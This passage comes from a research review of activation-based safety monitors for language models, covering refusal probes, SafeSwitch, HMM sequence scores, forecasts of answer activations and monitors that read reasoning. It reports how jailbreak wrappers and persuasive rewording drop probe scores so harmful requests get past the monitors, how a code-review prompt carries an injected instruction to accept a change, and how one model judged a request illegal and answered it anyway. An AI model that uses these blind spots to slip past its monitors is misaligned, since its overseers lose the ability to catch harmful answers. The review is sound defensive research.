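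The sample is small, and the researchers point out that the requests were overtly unsafe. The descriptions may also contain errors. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested one released autoencoder by checking which of several descriptions best matched an activation. The test selected the true description over descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternatives each differed from the true description by a single false claim, it selected the true one only 60 percent of the time, with a standard error of about 7 points, where chance is 50 percent. Errors of detail matter less for a broad category such as safety concern, and the clean result on the harmless questions suggests that the category itself was reliable here.

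### Whether the two studies conflict

Both studies find a sign of harm while the model is reading the request, but this sign does not settle whether the model will refuse. The studies seem to disagree about when the refusal becomes visible. Mishra and colleagues detect it at the last prompt token, before the reply begins, while in the medical descriptions it rarely appears until the model is writing.

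The evidence from the probes is stronger. The final-layer activation at the last prompt token determines the probabilities for the first token of the reply, so if a refusal starts with an apology, that activation must already give the apology a substantial probability. Mishra and colleagues also tested Gemma 3 27B, the model in the medical study. Among harmful prompts, Latent Guard separated those the model refused from those it answered with an AUROC of 0.93 at the last prompt token and 0.65 at the last instruction token. The activations may therefore start to reflect refusal before the descriptions in the medical study start to mention it.

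The difference in method is a likely reason. Mishra and colleagues used readers that contrast refused and answered prompts, so even a faint difference can determine the score. A description that has to help reconstruct the whole activation will tend to cover its most prominent features, and refusal may not be one of them. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found that the refusal direction in OLMo-3 7B was among those along which activations varied least. Nobody has shown this for Gemma 3 27B, so the explanation is a conjecture.

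The medical data also contain weak evidence of an early signal. Refusal appeared while the model was reading 5 of the 14 requests it refused and none of the 6 it answered. With so few requests, this difference could easily be chance, but it is hardly evidence against an early signal. Applying a probe and the autoencoder to the same activations at the last prompt token for a few hundred requests would show how much the descriptions leave out.

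### When the model is willing to comply

Reading the plan takes little compute and can show whether a model is about to refuse. But it has a basic flaw as a safeguard, because the score falls as the model becomes more willing to answer a harmful request. For example, Gemma 3 12B was given a persuasive request about creating fraudulent documents, supposedly to help prevent fraud, and started to explain how people fabricate invoices. Latent Guard missed the request at both positions, and Llama Guard 3 missed it too. The same happened with 411 of the 750 persuasive requests to this model, although string matching determined which counted as answered.

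Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured the problem with better labels. He wrote indirect, direct and blunt versions of 647 harmful requests, sampled eight replies to each version from Gemma 4 31B, and had language models judge whether the replies complied. The model complied at least once with 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones. Karne then set Latent Guard's threshold so that it flagged 1 percent of ordinary conversations. At that threshold, Latent Guard caught 66 percent of the indirect requests the model refused but only 24 percent of those the model answered.

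This version of Latent Guard read the last instruction token instead of the position that reflects the refusal, but this did not solve the problem. The harm reading fell as the wording became less explicit, and the model tended to answer the less explicit requests. In the medical study, by contrast, signs of concern accompanied all six compliant answers, probably because the requests were so blatant.

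A monitor that does not use the model's activations can have the same weakness. Llama Guard 3 flagged 26 percent of the indirect requests the model refused and 4 percent of those it answered. An operator choosing a safeguard should therefore measure the detection rate on requests the model answers, because flagging a request the model would have refused anyway prevents no harm.

Karne fine-tuned another text classifier, Qwen3Guard, on harmful and harmless requests at all three levels of explicitness, which raised its detection rate on new harmful requests that the model answered from 24 to 89 percent. Mishra and colleagues also tested Jev, a commercial model that estimates the probability of harm from the prompt and a written definition. At the same false-alarm rate as the models' refusals, Jev caught 67 percent of the harmful reworded prompts and 52 percent of those that counted as answered.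 However, it requires a separate call for every prompt. Of the harmful requests that it flagged in plain wording at its default threshold, it missed 46 percent once they included a persuasive argument.

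## Jailbreak prompts missed by a probe on the last prompt token

Latent Guard may have missed Karne's indirect requests because their wording contained less evidence of harm. A jailbreak wrapper allows a cleaner test because it can leave a blunt request unchanged and only add text around it, such as a role for the model to play. Doda used wrappers to study why a probe flags a harmful request on its own but misses the same request inside a jailbreak.

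### SafeSwitch and the wrapped requests

The probes follow the design of a safeguard that Han, Qian and colleagues (2025) introduced in *SafeSwitch*. It has two small neural networks. One estimates the probability that the request is harmful, and the other the probability that the model will comply with it. SafeSwitch multiplies them:

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful request) × P(compliance)

If the product of the harmfulness and compliance scores exceeds 0.5, SafeSwitch replaces the model's output layer with one trained to refuse. The product can exceed 0.5 only if both scores do, so the safeguard stays off when the harmfulness score is below 0.5, regardless of the compliance score.

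In its main tests, SafeSwitch reads activations after three generated tokens, so it monitors the answer, though very early, even though Han and colleagues describe it as prediction before generation. Late-layer probes at the last prompt token of Llama 3.1 8B did reach F1 scores above 85 percent. Waiting for the three tokens improved the compliance estimate but made the harmfulness estimate worse.

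Doda tests only the harmfulness network, at the last prompt token. He uses the released version for Llama 3.1 8B and trains equivalents for Mistral 7B and OLMo3 7B. The harmful training prompts come from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark with 45 categories of unsafe request. GPT-4o wrote most of the harmless ones by keeping a harmful prompt's sentence structure and changing its content.

Doda made 900 test prompts by putting held-out SORRY-Bench requests into jailbreak templates from another benchmark, HarmBench. He measured false alarms on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones.

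| Model | Plain harmful requests flagged | Wrapped requests flagged | Wrapped requests missed | False alarms on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.0% | 72.2% | 250 | 23.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 94.6% | 86.9% | 118 | 32.5% |
| OLMo3 7B | 95.0% | 63.6% | 328 | 36.0% |

The jailbreak wrapper, more than unfamiliar data, causes Doda's probes to miss these prompts. The probes flagged 96 to 100 percent of the plain harmful requests in two other collections. Probes do often fail on unfamiliar data, though. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that harmful-prompt probes with over 98 percent accuracy on familiar data lost 15 to 99 percentage points on new datasets, apparently because they had learned surface patterns.

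A lower threshold would catch more wrapped requests, but false alarms on XSTest are already high and would rise further. Doda reports results only at a threshold of 0.5, so it is unclear how steep the trade-off is.

The training prompts may also have been less plain than he says. SORRY-Bench includes 20 jailbreak techniques, and Han and colleagues list errors on a request in heavy slang and on one hidden among harmless tasks. If the training prompts contained similar disguises, the probes failed on new kinds of disguise despite being trained on others.

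### Three causes of a miss

A miss at the last prompt token can have three causes, and each calls for a different repair.

| Cause | Result that would confirm it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt activation contains a usable sign of harm | Probes trained on wrapped prompts fail at every token | Use a separate text classifier or monitor the answer |
| The sign is present at earlier tokens but not at the last one | Probes trained on wrapped prompts work at earlier tokens and fail at the last | Read more tokens |
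| The sign is present at the last token, in a direction the probe does not use | A probe trained on wrapped prompts works at the last token | Retrain the probe on wrapped prompts |

These tests would need harmless requests in the same wrappers, or the new probes could succeed just by detecting the wrappers. Doda did not train probes on wrapped prompts, so his evidence about the causes is indirect.

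Larger probes did not consistently detect more wrapped requests. Widening the probes' first layer from 64 to 1,024 weighted sums of the activation raised detection from 72.2 to 78.0 percent on Llama, barely changed it on Mistral, and lowered it from 63.6 to 55.7 percent on OLMo3. More capacity doesn't help much if training on the prompts doesn't lead the probe to use the relevant direction.

Doda also looked for that direction. A change in the activation that leaves all 64 sums the same cannot affect the score. He subtracted the average activation of harmless training prompts from that of missed jailbreaks, and calculated what share of the difference's squared length could affect the sums. The share was 3.5 percent for Llama, 2.4 percent for Mistral and 3.2 percent for OLMo3. For the difference between plain harmful and harmless prompts, it was 9.0, 12.3 and 12.6 percent, respectively.

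This is consistent with the probe ignoring a useful direction, but it is weak evidence for that. Doda selected the missed prompts because the probe scored them low, so they had to look like harmless prompts in the directions the probe uses. The difference in the other directions may come from the wrapper rather than from harm. Harmless requests in the same wrappers could differ from the training prompts in the same way.

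### High scores before the last token

Doda applied the unchanged probe at every prompt token to look for signs of harm before the last one. He could locate the original request word for word in 279 of the 696 missed prompts (40 percent). In all 279, the probe's score exceeded the threshold somewhere within the request but fell below it by the last token.

| Model | Missed prompts with a located request | Highest score within the request | Score at the last prompt token |
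|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87 of 250 | 0.998 | 0.174 |
| Mistral 7B | 65 of 118 | 0.998 | 0.168 |
| OLMo3 7B | 127 of 328 | 0.946 | 0.121 |

Doda concludes that evidence of harm is available earlier in the prompt but no longer reaches the probe at the end. This is plausible because text after the request can change activations only at later tokens, and the activation at the last prompt token also has to reflect the wrapper's instructions about how to reply.

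However, a peak score of 0.998 inside a harmful request doesn't show that the probe has recognised the harm. On Llama, the highest score in a harmless XSTest prompt also averaged 0.998, although the score at the last token averaged only 0.229. Doda acknowledges that high scores at intermediate tokens are unreliable on their own.

As a control, he scored harmful requests without the jailbreak wrapper the same way. Their scores stayed high at the last token, which confirms that the wrapper lowers the final score. But the control included no harmless requests, so it can't show that the earlier peaks reflect harm. He could test this by comparing harmful and harmless requests at the same place in the same wrapper.

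### Taking the maximum over all tokens

The obvious remedy is to flag a prompt if any token scores above the threshold. With the threshold still at 0.5, this rule flagged every wrapped prompt on all three models, but it also flagged every XSTest prompt.

False alarms accumulate over tokens as they do over the steps of an agent's task. If each of 50 tokens independently had a 5 percent chance of raising a false alarm, a harmless prompt would be flagged 92 percent of the time. Real token scores are not independent, but a more basic problem is that the probe was trained only on the last prompt token, so its weights and threshold may not work on other tokens. A single template token that always scored above 0.5 would cause every prompt to be flagged. Doda does not report which tokens produced the maximum score.

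Setting a new threshold for the maximum would reduce the false alarms, but the maximum may also rank examples less accurately. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared the two readings by AUROC in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. The last token separated the classes better than the maximum over tokens on all three of their models, for both concepts they studied this way, truthfulness and sentiment.

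A detector that takes the maximum during training can do much better. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), a false-claim detector trained this way beat probes at fixed positions by 7 to 22 AUROC points on the longest factual answers. Those detectors read answers, so the gain may not carry over to prompts, but it shows that taking the maximum can work well.

Other designs avoid relying on a single token. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a probe that averages over windows of ten neighbouring tokens and then takes the highest average. This reduces the effect of an isolated spike, while a harmful passage in a long text can still stand out.

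### A score for the whole sequence

Doda's alternative uses all the activations in the user's text and, like the probe, finishes before the first generated token. He trained it on the same plain prompts in four steps:

1. Collect the activations at the prompt tokens of equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, and find the 64 directions along which they vary most. This is principal component analysis (PCA), and it reduces each activation to 64 numbers.
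2. Fit a hidden Markov model (HMM) to the sequences from the harmful prompts. It treats each token as belonging to one of two unobserved states. Each state produces activations around its own average, and fixed probabilities govern the switches between states.
3. Fit a second HMM to the sequences from the harmless prompts.
4. Calculate how probable a new sequence is under each HMM, and compare the two.

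For a sequence z of T tokens, the score is

s(z) = [log p_harmful(z) − log p_harmless(z)] / T

The threshold is the value that best separates the two kinds of training prompt. The log-probability of a sequence is a sum with one term per token, so s is an average over tokens and a single spike has limited influence. If one token in a 50-token prompt adds 10 to the difference and each of the other 49 subtracts 0.3, the total is −4.7 and the score is about −0.09. The sequence then looks slightly more like a harmless prompt, although the maximum rule would have reacted to the spike.

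| Model | False alarms on XSTest | Probe's misses recovered | Wrapped requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.5% | 236 of 250 | 98.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 15.0% | 106 of 118 | 97.0% |
| OLMo3 7B | 6.0% | 310 of 328 | 97.0% |

The sequence score beats the probe on both measures for every model. The counts imply that it misses only about 3 wrapped prompts on Llama, 15 on Mistral and 9 on OLMo3 that the probe catches. Han and colleagues suggested that SafeSwitch misjudges some XSTest prompts because it uses only the final token, and the drop in false alarms supports this.

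The additional computation should be small. Reducing one activation to 64 numbers takes about 262,000 multiplications for Llama, which has 8 billion parameters. But the system has to capture an activation for every token of the user's text instead of just one, and Doda does not report how much delay this adds. Doda also does not report how many plain harmful requests the sequence score catches.

It is also unclear why the score works. Doda motivates it by observing that the probe's score rises and falls in missed jailbreaks, but the HMMs were trained on plain prompts, which contain no examples of a wrapper causing that pattern. The gain may come from averaging over many tokens. Comparing the HMMs with a classifier that averages the activations, or shuffling the tokens before scoring, would show whether token order matters.

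More seriously, all the wrapped prompts in the test are harmful and none of the XSTest prompts have a jailbreak template, so a score that rises for any long or theatrical prompt would do well on both measures. Doda reports that the score correlates only weakly to moderately with length within each set, from −0.03 to 0.48, but the difference in length between the sets could still affect the results. The risk is real, since a linear probe tested by Mishra and colleagues flagged most harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers at one threshold. Doda presents the method as a diagnostic, not a detector ready for use.

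### Harmful prompts and harmful answers

Every wrapped prompt in Doda's test counts as a positive because it contains a harmful request. He did not label the model's answers, so the detection rates measure how well a monitor recognises harmful requests, and a miss does not mean that the model complied with the request.

Han and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B without SafeSwitch gave unsafe answers to 58 percent of SORRY-Bench prompts but only 6 percent of HarmBench prompts. Doda's probes flagged at least 96 percent of plain HarmBench requests. If the 6 percent rate also held for the flagged requests, about 94 percent of the alarms on Llama would be for requests the model would have handled safely.

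The labels fit two explanations for the missed jailbreaks. Activations at the last prompt token reflect the coming refusal more than the harmfulness of the request, so a probe trained there on plain prompts may partly detect refusal. A wrapper that gets the model to comply would then also lower the probe's score, and the misses would be concentrated among the requests the model answers. Alternatively, the wrapper may make the activation unlike those the probe was trained on while the model still refuses, and many of the misses would then be harmless. Sampling 20 answers to each of the 900 wrapped prompts and comparing the behaviour rate q(x) of the caught and missed prompts would distinguish these explanations. It would also show whether the sequence score catches the missed prompts with high q(x).

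*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) comes closer to a forecast, because its probes read the prompt and predict whether the jailbreak will succeed. The researchers took the ten most successful types of attack, trained the probes on nine and tested them on the tenth. Mean accuracy on the new type was typically below 70 percent, and often worse than random guessing. The probes did consistently better only on a Mistral model without safety training. Doda's sequence score transferred well to wrappers outside its training data, but it had to recognise a harmful request, which stays the same across wrappers. Whether the request succeeds depends on the wrapper and on the model's safety training.

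## Forecasting the answer's activations from the prompt

A probe that predicts refusals or successful jailbreaks maps the prompt's activations directly to a label, so someone has to judge the answers to every training prompt. He and Jiralerspong first forecast the answer's activations, which needs no labels, and then apply their answer probe to the forecast. They also test a direct probe on the prompt and a probe on the actual answer on the same test prompts, so prompt-only and answer-side monitoring can be compared directly.

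### The target and the four forecasters

The monitored model is Qwen3.5-9B. At layer 18, each token of an answer has an activation of 4,096 numbers, and averaging these over the whole answer gives one vector, A(x, s), for prompt x and random seed s. Different rollouts of a prompt give different vectors, so each prompt has a mean vector and some spread around it:

μ(x) = average of A(x, s) over all seeds s

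He and Jiralerspong call their forecasters context-answer metamodels. Two predict only μ(x), and the other two predict the whole distribution of answer vectors.

| Forecaster | Input | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | activation at the last prompt token | multiplies the activation by a matrix |
| MLP | activations of the whole prompt, averaged into 32 bins | passes a weighted average of the bins through a small neural network |
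| Gaussian | same as the MLP | puts a bell-shaped spread around the MLP's prediction |
| Flow | same as the MLP | turns random noise into a plausible answer vector in 32 steps, with a new result for each draw of noise |

The researchers trained the forecasters on 500,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations, with four answers to each prompt. They tested the forecasters on 3,000 other prompts from that collection and on two unfamiliar sets, IFEval and WeirdChat. IFEval has 541 prompts that test how well a model follows instructions. WeirdChat has 2,660 prompts from a catalogue of unexpected AI behaviour that the research organisation Transluce compiled by automatic search.

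Their main measure is R², the share of the variation in mean answer vectors across prompts that the forecast accounts for. It is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one that always predicts the overall average.

| Forecaster and input | LMSYS | WeirdChat | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, last prompt token | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| MLP, last prompt token | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| MLP, 32 bins | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
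| MLP, every prompt token | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Flow, 32 bins | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

Reading the whole prompt helped the MLP most on IFEval, possibly because the activation at the last token does not retain every instruction in a detailed request. The linear forecaster was the best of the three with few training prompts, but stopped improving much earlier than the others.

A forecast can have a high R² and still not be useful for monitoring. Most of the variation between answer vectors probably comes from topic, language and format. If only 1 percent of the variation lay along the direction that separates deceptive answers from honest ones, a forecast with an R² of 0.87 could fail to predict any of that 1 percent. Only a test on behaviour can show whether the forecast captures this difference.

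### The behaviour test on WeirdChat

The researchers trained logistic-regression probes on the activations of real WeirdChat answers that GPT-6 Luna had labelled, then applied the probes to the forecast activations for 532 test prompts. The direct probe predicted the same labels from the prompt's activations, without forecasting an answer. It was a strong baseline, chosen from several designs that included neural networks reading the whole prompt.

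The forecasters used here were new, trained on both LMSYS and the 1,596 WeirdChat training prompts. The two collections had equal total weight, so each WeirdChat prompt counted about 313 times as much as an LMSYS prompt. The behaviour results therefore don't show that the method works on unfamiliar kinds of prompt, although the R² figures above come from forecasters that were not trained on WeirdChat.

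The main score is AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of alarms that are real, recall is the detection rate, and AUPRC averages precision over all levels of recall. Suppose 2 of 10 answers are bad and a monitor ranks them first and fourth. With a threshold just low enough to catch the first bad answer, 1 of 1 alarms is real. With one just low enough to catch both, 2 of 4 are. The AUPRC is the average of 1 and 0.5, or 0.75. A monitor that scores answers at random has an expected precision equal to the base rate, here 0.2, at any threshold. An AUPRC of 0.3 is therefore impressive when 2 percent of answers are bad but poor when 25 percent are.

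He and Jiralerspong report results for four groups of behaviour: any of the behaviours WeirdChat targets, safety failures, self-harm or eating disorders, and deception or false claims of capability. The MLP forecast had a higher AUPRC than the direct probe in all four, though they describe some of the gains as small.

At least one forecaster had a higher AUROC than the direct probe in every group. This is weaker evidence, because if each of the four forecasters independently had an even chance of beating the probe, at least one would do so in 15 of 16 groups on average. The best forecaster was also different in each group: the Gaussian for any target behaviour, the flow for safety failures, the MLP for self-harm and the linear one for deception. With 532 test prompts, chance could easily produce this pattern.

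The forecasts add no information to the prompt's activations, so their advantage probably comes from the training data. The forecasters learned from 2 million unlabelled answers, while the direct probe learned only from the labelled WeirdChat prompts. If so, the advantage should shrink as the number of labelled prompts grows, which the researchers did not test. The method would still be useful for rare behaviours, since generating answers is much easier than finding and labelling bad ones.

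### Predicting the mean or the whole distribution

In principle, forecasting the distribution of activations should work better for rare behaviour than forecasting only the mean. Suppose 10 percent of the answers to a prompt score +6 on a logistic probe and the rest score −4. The mean score is −3, which the probe converts to a risk of 5 percent. Converting each score separately and averaging the results gives 12 percent, which is closer to the actual rate.

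The Gaussian and flow forecasters captured some of the differences in spread. On LMSYS prompts, the rank correlation between predicted and observed spread was 0.83 for the Gaussian and 0.69 for the flow. On WeirdChat, it was about 0.6 for both, and both overestimated the average spread by a factor of nearly two. On the behaviour test, using the predicted distribution did not consistently improve on the MLP's single prediction.

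The flow forecast also takes much more compute than the MLP. For one prompt, it uses 1,024 samples of 32 steps each, or 32,768 passes through a network of 353 million parameters. That is roughly as much arithmetic as Qwen3.5-9B needs to generate 1,300 tokens, so an operator could instead generate an answer or two and read them. The MLP needs less than 2 percent of the arithmetic that Qwen3.5-9B needs for a single token.

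### One score for four answers

The forecasts and the direct probe use only the prompt, so they give its four answers the same score and cannot rank a deceptive one above the rest.

Comparisons between answers to the same prompt hardly affect AUROC, however. If one in ten of the test set's 2,128 answers were bad, the roughly 213 bad and 1,915 good answers would form about 408,000 pairs. At most 639 of those pairs could come from the same prompt. Comparisons between prompts lower AUROC more, because good answers to risky prompts score as high as the bad ones.

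A prompt-only monitor gives every answer to the same prompt the same score, which lowers its AUPRC more than its AUROC. Suppose 20 of 100 prompts produce bad answers half the time, the other 80 never do, and each prompt gets four answers, so that 40 of the 400 answers are bad. Even if it predicted every rate exactly, the monitor would give the same high score to all 80 answers to the risky prompts, half of which are good. Its AUROC would be 0.94, but its AUPRC would be only 0.5. A perfect monitor that reads the answers would score 1.0 on both.

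The WeirdChat labels would allow a rough estimate of how much of the gap to the actual-answer probe would remain even with the best possible prompt-only monitor. Each answer would be scored by the share of bad answers among the other three to the same prompt. If the MLP forecast ranked answers as well as these scores do, a better forecaster might improve little on it.

### Forecasts from another model's activations

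All these monitors read the activations of the model that will answer. To test whether this is necessary, He and Jiralerspong ran the same prompts through an older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and used its activations to forecast the answers of Qwen3.5-9B and Google's Gemma 4 12B. For comparison, they trained matching forecasters on each answering model's own prompt activations. Each forecaster was trained on 100,000 prompts.

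| Answers forecast | Forecaster | R² from Qwen2.5 | R² from the answering model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Linear | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3.5 | MLP | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3.5 | Flow | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 4 | Linear | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 | MLP | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Gemma 4 | Flow | 0.80 | 0.83 |

Qwen2.5's activations depend only on the prompt's text and its own weights, so they are a strong text baseline. The forecaster learns from the training answers how Qwen3.5 or Gemma 4 tends to answer, so Qwen2.5 only has to represent the request well. Similarity between the Qwen models is unlikely to explain the result, because switching to Qwen2.5 worsened the forecasts less for Gemma 4, which has a different developer and tokenizer, than for Qwen3.5.

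The loss looks larger when measured by the variation the forecast misses. For the MLP, using Qwen2.5 increased the missed variation by 35 percent for Qwen3.5 and 18 percent for Gemma 4. The researchers did not apply the behaviour probes to these forecasts, so the variation missed with Qwen2.5 could be unimportant detail or could include the behaviours a monitor is meant to catch.

### The same text, processed again

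*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) keeps the model fixed and changes only the run that the monitor reads. In the main task, a model reads an online post whose author asks whether they were in the wrong. The user adds a hint such as "I think the author is in the wrong", and the model replies with a single letter for yes or no. The monitor must predict whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. The researchers found the true label by running the prompt without the hint, and kept only cases where the model's answer with the hint agreed with it. In a second task, the model reviews a proposed code change whose description contains an injected instruction to accept it.

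The monitor is a small set of extra weights that becomes active only after the model has answered, so it can use the activations from the entire exchange to answer a yes-or-no question about it. The researchers trained one monitor on the original run and others on altered versions of it, all with the labels from the original run. They paraphrased the prompt in one version. In another they kept the exact text but put the whole exchange into a single user message, and in a third they kept the text and format but added a system prompt stating that the exchange was a replay.

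| Task and model | AUROC, original run | Lead over paraphrase | Lead over the better exact-text version (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint, Qwen3-14B | 0.96 | 0.084 | 0.010 (0.003 to 0.018) |
| Hint, Qwen3-32B | 0.97 | 0.074 | 0.014 (0.009 to 0.019) |
| Hint, Gemma 4 12B | 0.98 | 0.067 | 0.004 (−0.002 to 0.010) |
| Hint, Gemma 4 31B | 0.97 | 0.102 | 0.009 (0.005 to 0.014) |
| Code review, Qwen3-14B | 0.94 | 0.058 | 0.011 (0.002 to 0.019) |
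| Code review, Gemma 4 12B | 0.80 | 0.022 | 0.009 (0.000 to 0.019) |

The original run should be compared with the exact-text versions, which it beats by about 0.01. Its lead over the paraphrase doesn't show that the original activations matter, because the paraphrase also loses the exact wording, on which the model's answer may depend. The gain from the original run was larger on cases where paraphrasing the prompt changed the true label, which suggests that the original activations help most when the outcome depends on small details of wording.

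These monitors are answer-side, since they also read the one-letter reply. But one baseline uses only what is available when the prompt ends. It takes the difference between the model's log-probabilities for the two possible letters, because a model that only weakly prefers the hinted answer would probably have chosen the other one without the hint. With no training, this score reached an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96 on the hint task. On the code reviews, it was nearly useless for Qwen3-14B, at 0.56, but for Gemma 4 12B it reached 0.82, slightly better than the trained monitor. It would be hard to apply to longer answers, where the first token may be a poor predictor of the outcome.

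Oldfield and colleagues also tested forecasting on Qwen3-14B. The monitor received the original run, in which the model answered a post without a hint, and had to predict whether a given hint would change the answer. The original run helped here too, so the benefit does not require activations from a run in which the model has already followed the hint. However, the monitor still had the answer from the original run, which an alarm at the end of the prompt would not have.

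Every monitor in these comparisons reads the activations of the same model, so the experiment measures only the value of the original run. The forecasts from Qwen2.5 measure the value of the original model.

### Questions about an answer not yet written

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) includes a test that comes closer to prompt-only monitoring and also uses outside models. The paper's main method fine-tunes Qwen3.6-27B to take on a separate role, the observer, and answer questions about its own behaviour. For half of the training examples, the researchers sampled five replies to a prompt and had another model write questions and answers about what the replies had in common. The observer learned to answer those questions from the prompt alone.

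The test has 489 multiple-choice items about replies that Qwen has not yet written. In one item, the prompt is a request for a dad joke, and the options for how the reply will open are a greeting, a question to the user, the joke itself or a preamble. Random guessing among four options would be right 25 percent of the time. The five kinds of item cover the reply's main topic, its opening words, how firmly it commits to a position, the specific example or value it names, and its format. The table shows accuracy on all items and on two of the five kinds.

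| Method | All items | Main topic | Example or value named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle (reads Qwen's activations) | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Observer | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Untrained Qwen, asked within the conversation | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Untrained Qwen, shown the prompt as quoted text | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| GLM-5.3, shown the prompt as quoted text | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| Cross-model observer | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.31 |

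The activation oracle is a version of Qwen trained to answer questions about activations that researchers insert into it. It may outperform the observer because it has practised similar tasks. A fifth of its training data was for predicting similar replies, and the test items come from the project that designed that training.

The cross-model observer is a different model from Qwen, trained on the same questions and answers about Qwen as the observer. The paper reports training two of these, Inkling-Small and Nemotron 3 Super, both larger than Qwen, but does not specify which one took this test. The observer beat it by 20 points, but that gap probably overstates the advantage of sharing Qwen's weights. GLM-5.3 doesn't share them either and had no training on Qwen's behaviour, yet it scored 5 points higher than the cross-model observer, so something other than the missing weights must have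 held the cross-model observer back.

The two results for untrained Qwen are more informative. Qwen predicted its own replies barely better than GLM-5.3 did when the prompt was quoted in a new conversation. When the question was asked in the original conversation, Qwen's accuracy rose by 8 points overall and by 23 points on the specific example or value. The question's wording also changed from "the assistant" to "you", so the activations of the original prompt may not explain the whole increase.

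In Oldfield and colleagues' experiment, putting the exchange into a single message had a much smaller effect, lowering AUROC on the hint task by between 0.004 and 0.014. They had trained a separate monitor for each format, so the training may have compensated for the change. The two drops are also not directly comparable, because AUROC and multiple-choice accuracy are different scales.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* reports a mean AUROC of 0.907 as its headline result, but the observer reads the assistant's output before judging it in all five evaluations behind that figure, so it does not measure forecasting. The observer beat the activation oracle in those evaluations, where the oracle averaged 0.796. The oracle did better on the prompt-only test, so an operator who chose between them by their scores on answers would have picked the worse forecaster.

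### Whether a monitor needs the model's own activations

The evidence suggests that forecasts of an answer's broad content depend on features of the request that any capable model can extract, with the rest learned from examples of the monitored model's answers. Forecasting details on which models differ seems to also require something specific to how the monitored model processes the prompt.

A request for a joke about fish largely fixes the topic, so an outside model can predict it. The choice of joke depends more on the training of the model that answers. The activation oracle beat GLM-5.3 by 16 points on the main topic and by 36 points on the specific example or value. If broad content also dominates R², that would explain why Qwen2.5 could forecast so much of Qwen3.5's and Gemma 4's answers.

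Harmful behaviour could belong to either category. If nearly every model answers a request badly, a monitor can predict the bad answer without access to the particular model. But models often differ in what they refuse, and the scores that Mishra and colleagues read at the last prompt token partly reflected those differences. An outside monitor may do well on the kinds of prompt it has seen and fall behind on new ones, as the text baselines of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues did when the questions changed from trivia to cities.

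A direct test would apply He and Jiralerspong's WeirdChat behaviour probes to their forecasts from Qwen2.5's activations, and score the results only on prompts where Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5 behave differently. If the forecasts still matched those from Qwen3.5's own activations, an operator could run each prompt through a small open model to monitor a model whose activations are inaccessible, such as one available only through a company's API.

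Such a monitor would still need answers from the monitored model for training, and those answers can go out of date. Fine-tuning Qwen3.6-27B as an observer changed its ordinary replies, even though the researchers had trained it to preserve them. When they rechecked 60 of the behaviour-prediction prompts, only 70 percent of the original labels still applied, though some may have been unreliable from the start. An outside monitor cannot detect such a change from the prompt, because updating the monitored model does not alter the monitor's activations.

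## Monitors that read the reasoning or the start of the answer

Researchers often call a prediction "early" when a monitor makes it during the model's reasoning, before the final answer. Such a monitor still reads text the model has generated, so its score does not show that the prompt alone would have been enough. The harm may also come before the final answer, because the reasoning can contain dangerous instructions.

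### Predicting refusal from the reasoning

Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, tried to predict whether the final replies of five open reasoning models would be safe. The models' developers had fine-tuned existing models on reasoning data, which weakened their refusals. One model wrote in its reasoning that a request was illegal and then gave harmful instructions anyway. All the prompts were harmful, so a monitor couldn't succeed just by recognising harmful requests.

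The researchers cut each reasoning text after every sentence, had the model answer from that point, and labelled the answer with an automated judge. A 500-token text has about 33 sentences, so one prompt yields about 33 labelled examples. The probe is a logistic regression on the last-layer activation at the end of the last kept sentence. The table gives F1 scores for finding safe replies from the 7-billion-parameter model s1.1-7B on three collections of harmful requests.

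| Monitor | StrongReject | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on activations | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, reading the reasoning | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| ModernBERT, a text classifier trained for the task | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Harmfulness classifier applied to the reasoning | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Random guesses at the base rate | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.33 |

Seven computer science graduate students did the same task on 60 examples. The mean F1 was 0.52 for those who first saw 100 labelled examples and 0.57 for those who saw none. A probe trained on the same 100 examples scored higher than both groups. Some students relied on the length of the reasoning or on words such as "illegal", but reported that neither was a consistent guide.

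On two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the probe had the highest F1 but not the highest AUPRC. On the Llama version, the probe's AUPRC was 0.54, compared with 0.61 for the best harmfulness classifier. Unlike AUPRC, F1 depends on the threshold, so some of the probe's F1 lead on these models may come from a threshold better suited to the task.

### How much of the reasoning the probe needs

In the main test, the reply follows immediately after the activation that the probe reads. Chan and colleagues measured forecasting separately by varying how many sentences the probe had read and how many were still to come before the reply. Probes trained for a particular combination of the two had F1 scores of 0.50 to 0.60 after 30 to 40 sentences, even when the reply was still 50 sentences away. After 0 to 5 sentences, their scores for distant replies were only 0.35 to 0.40.

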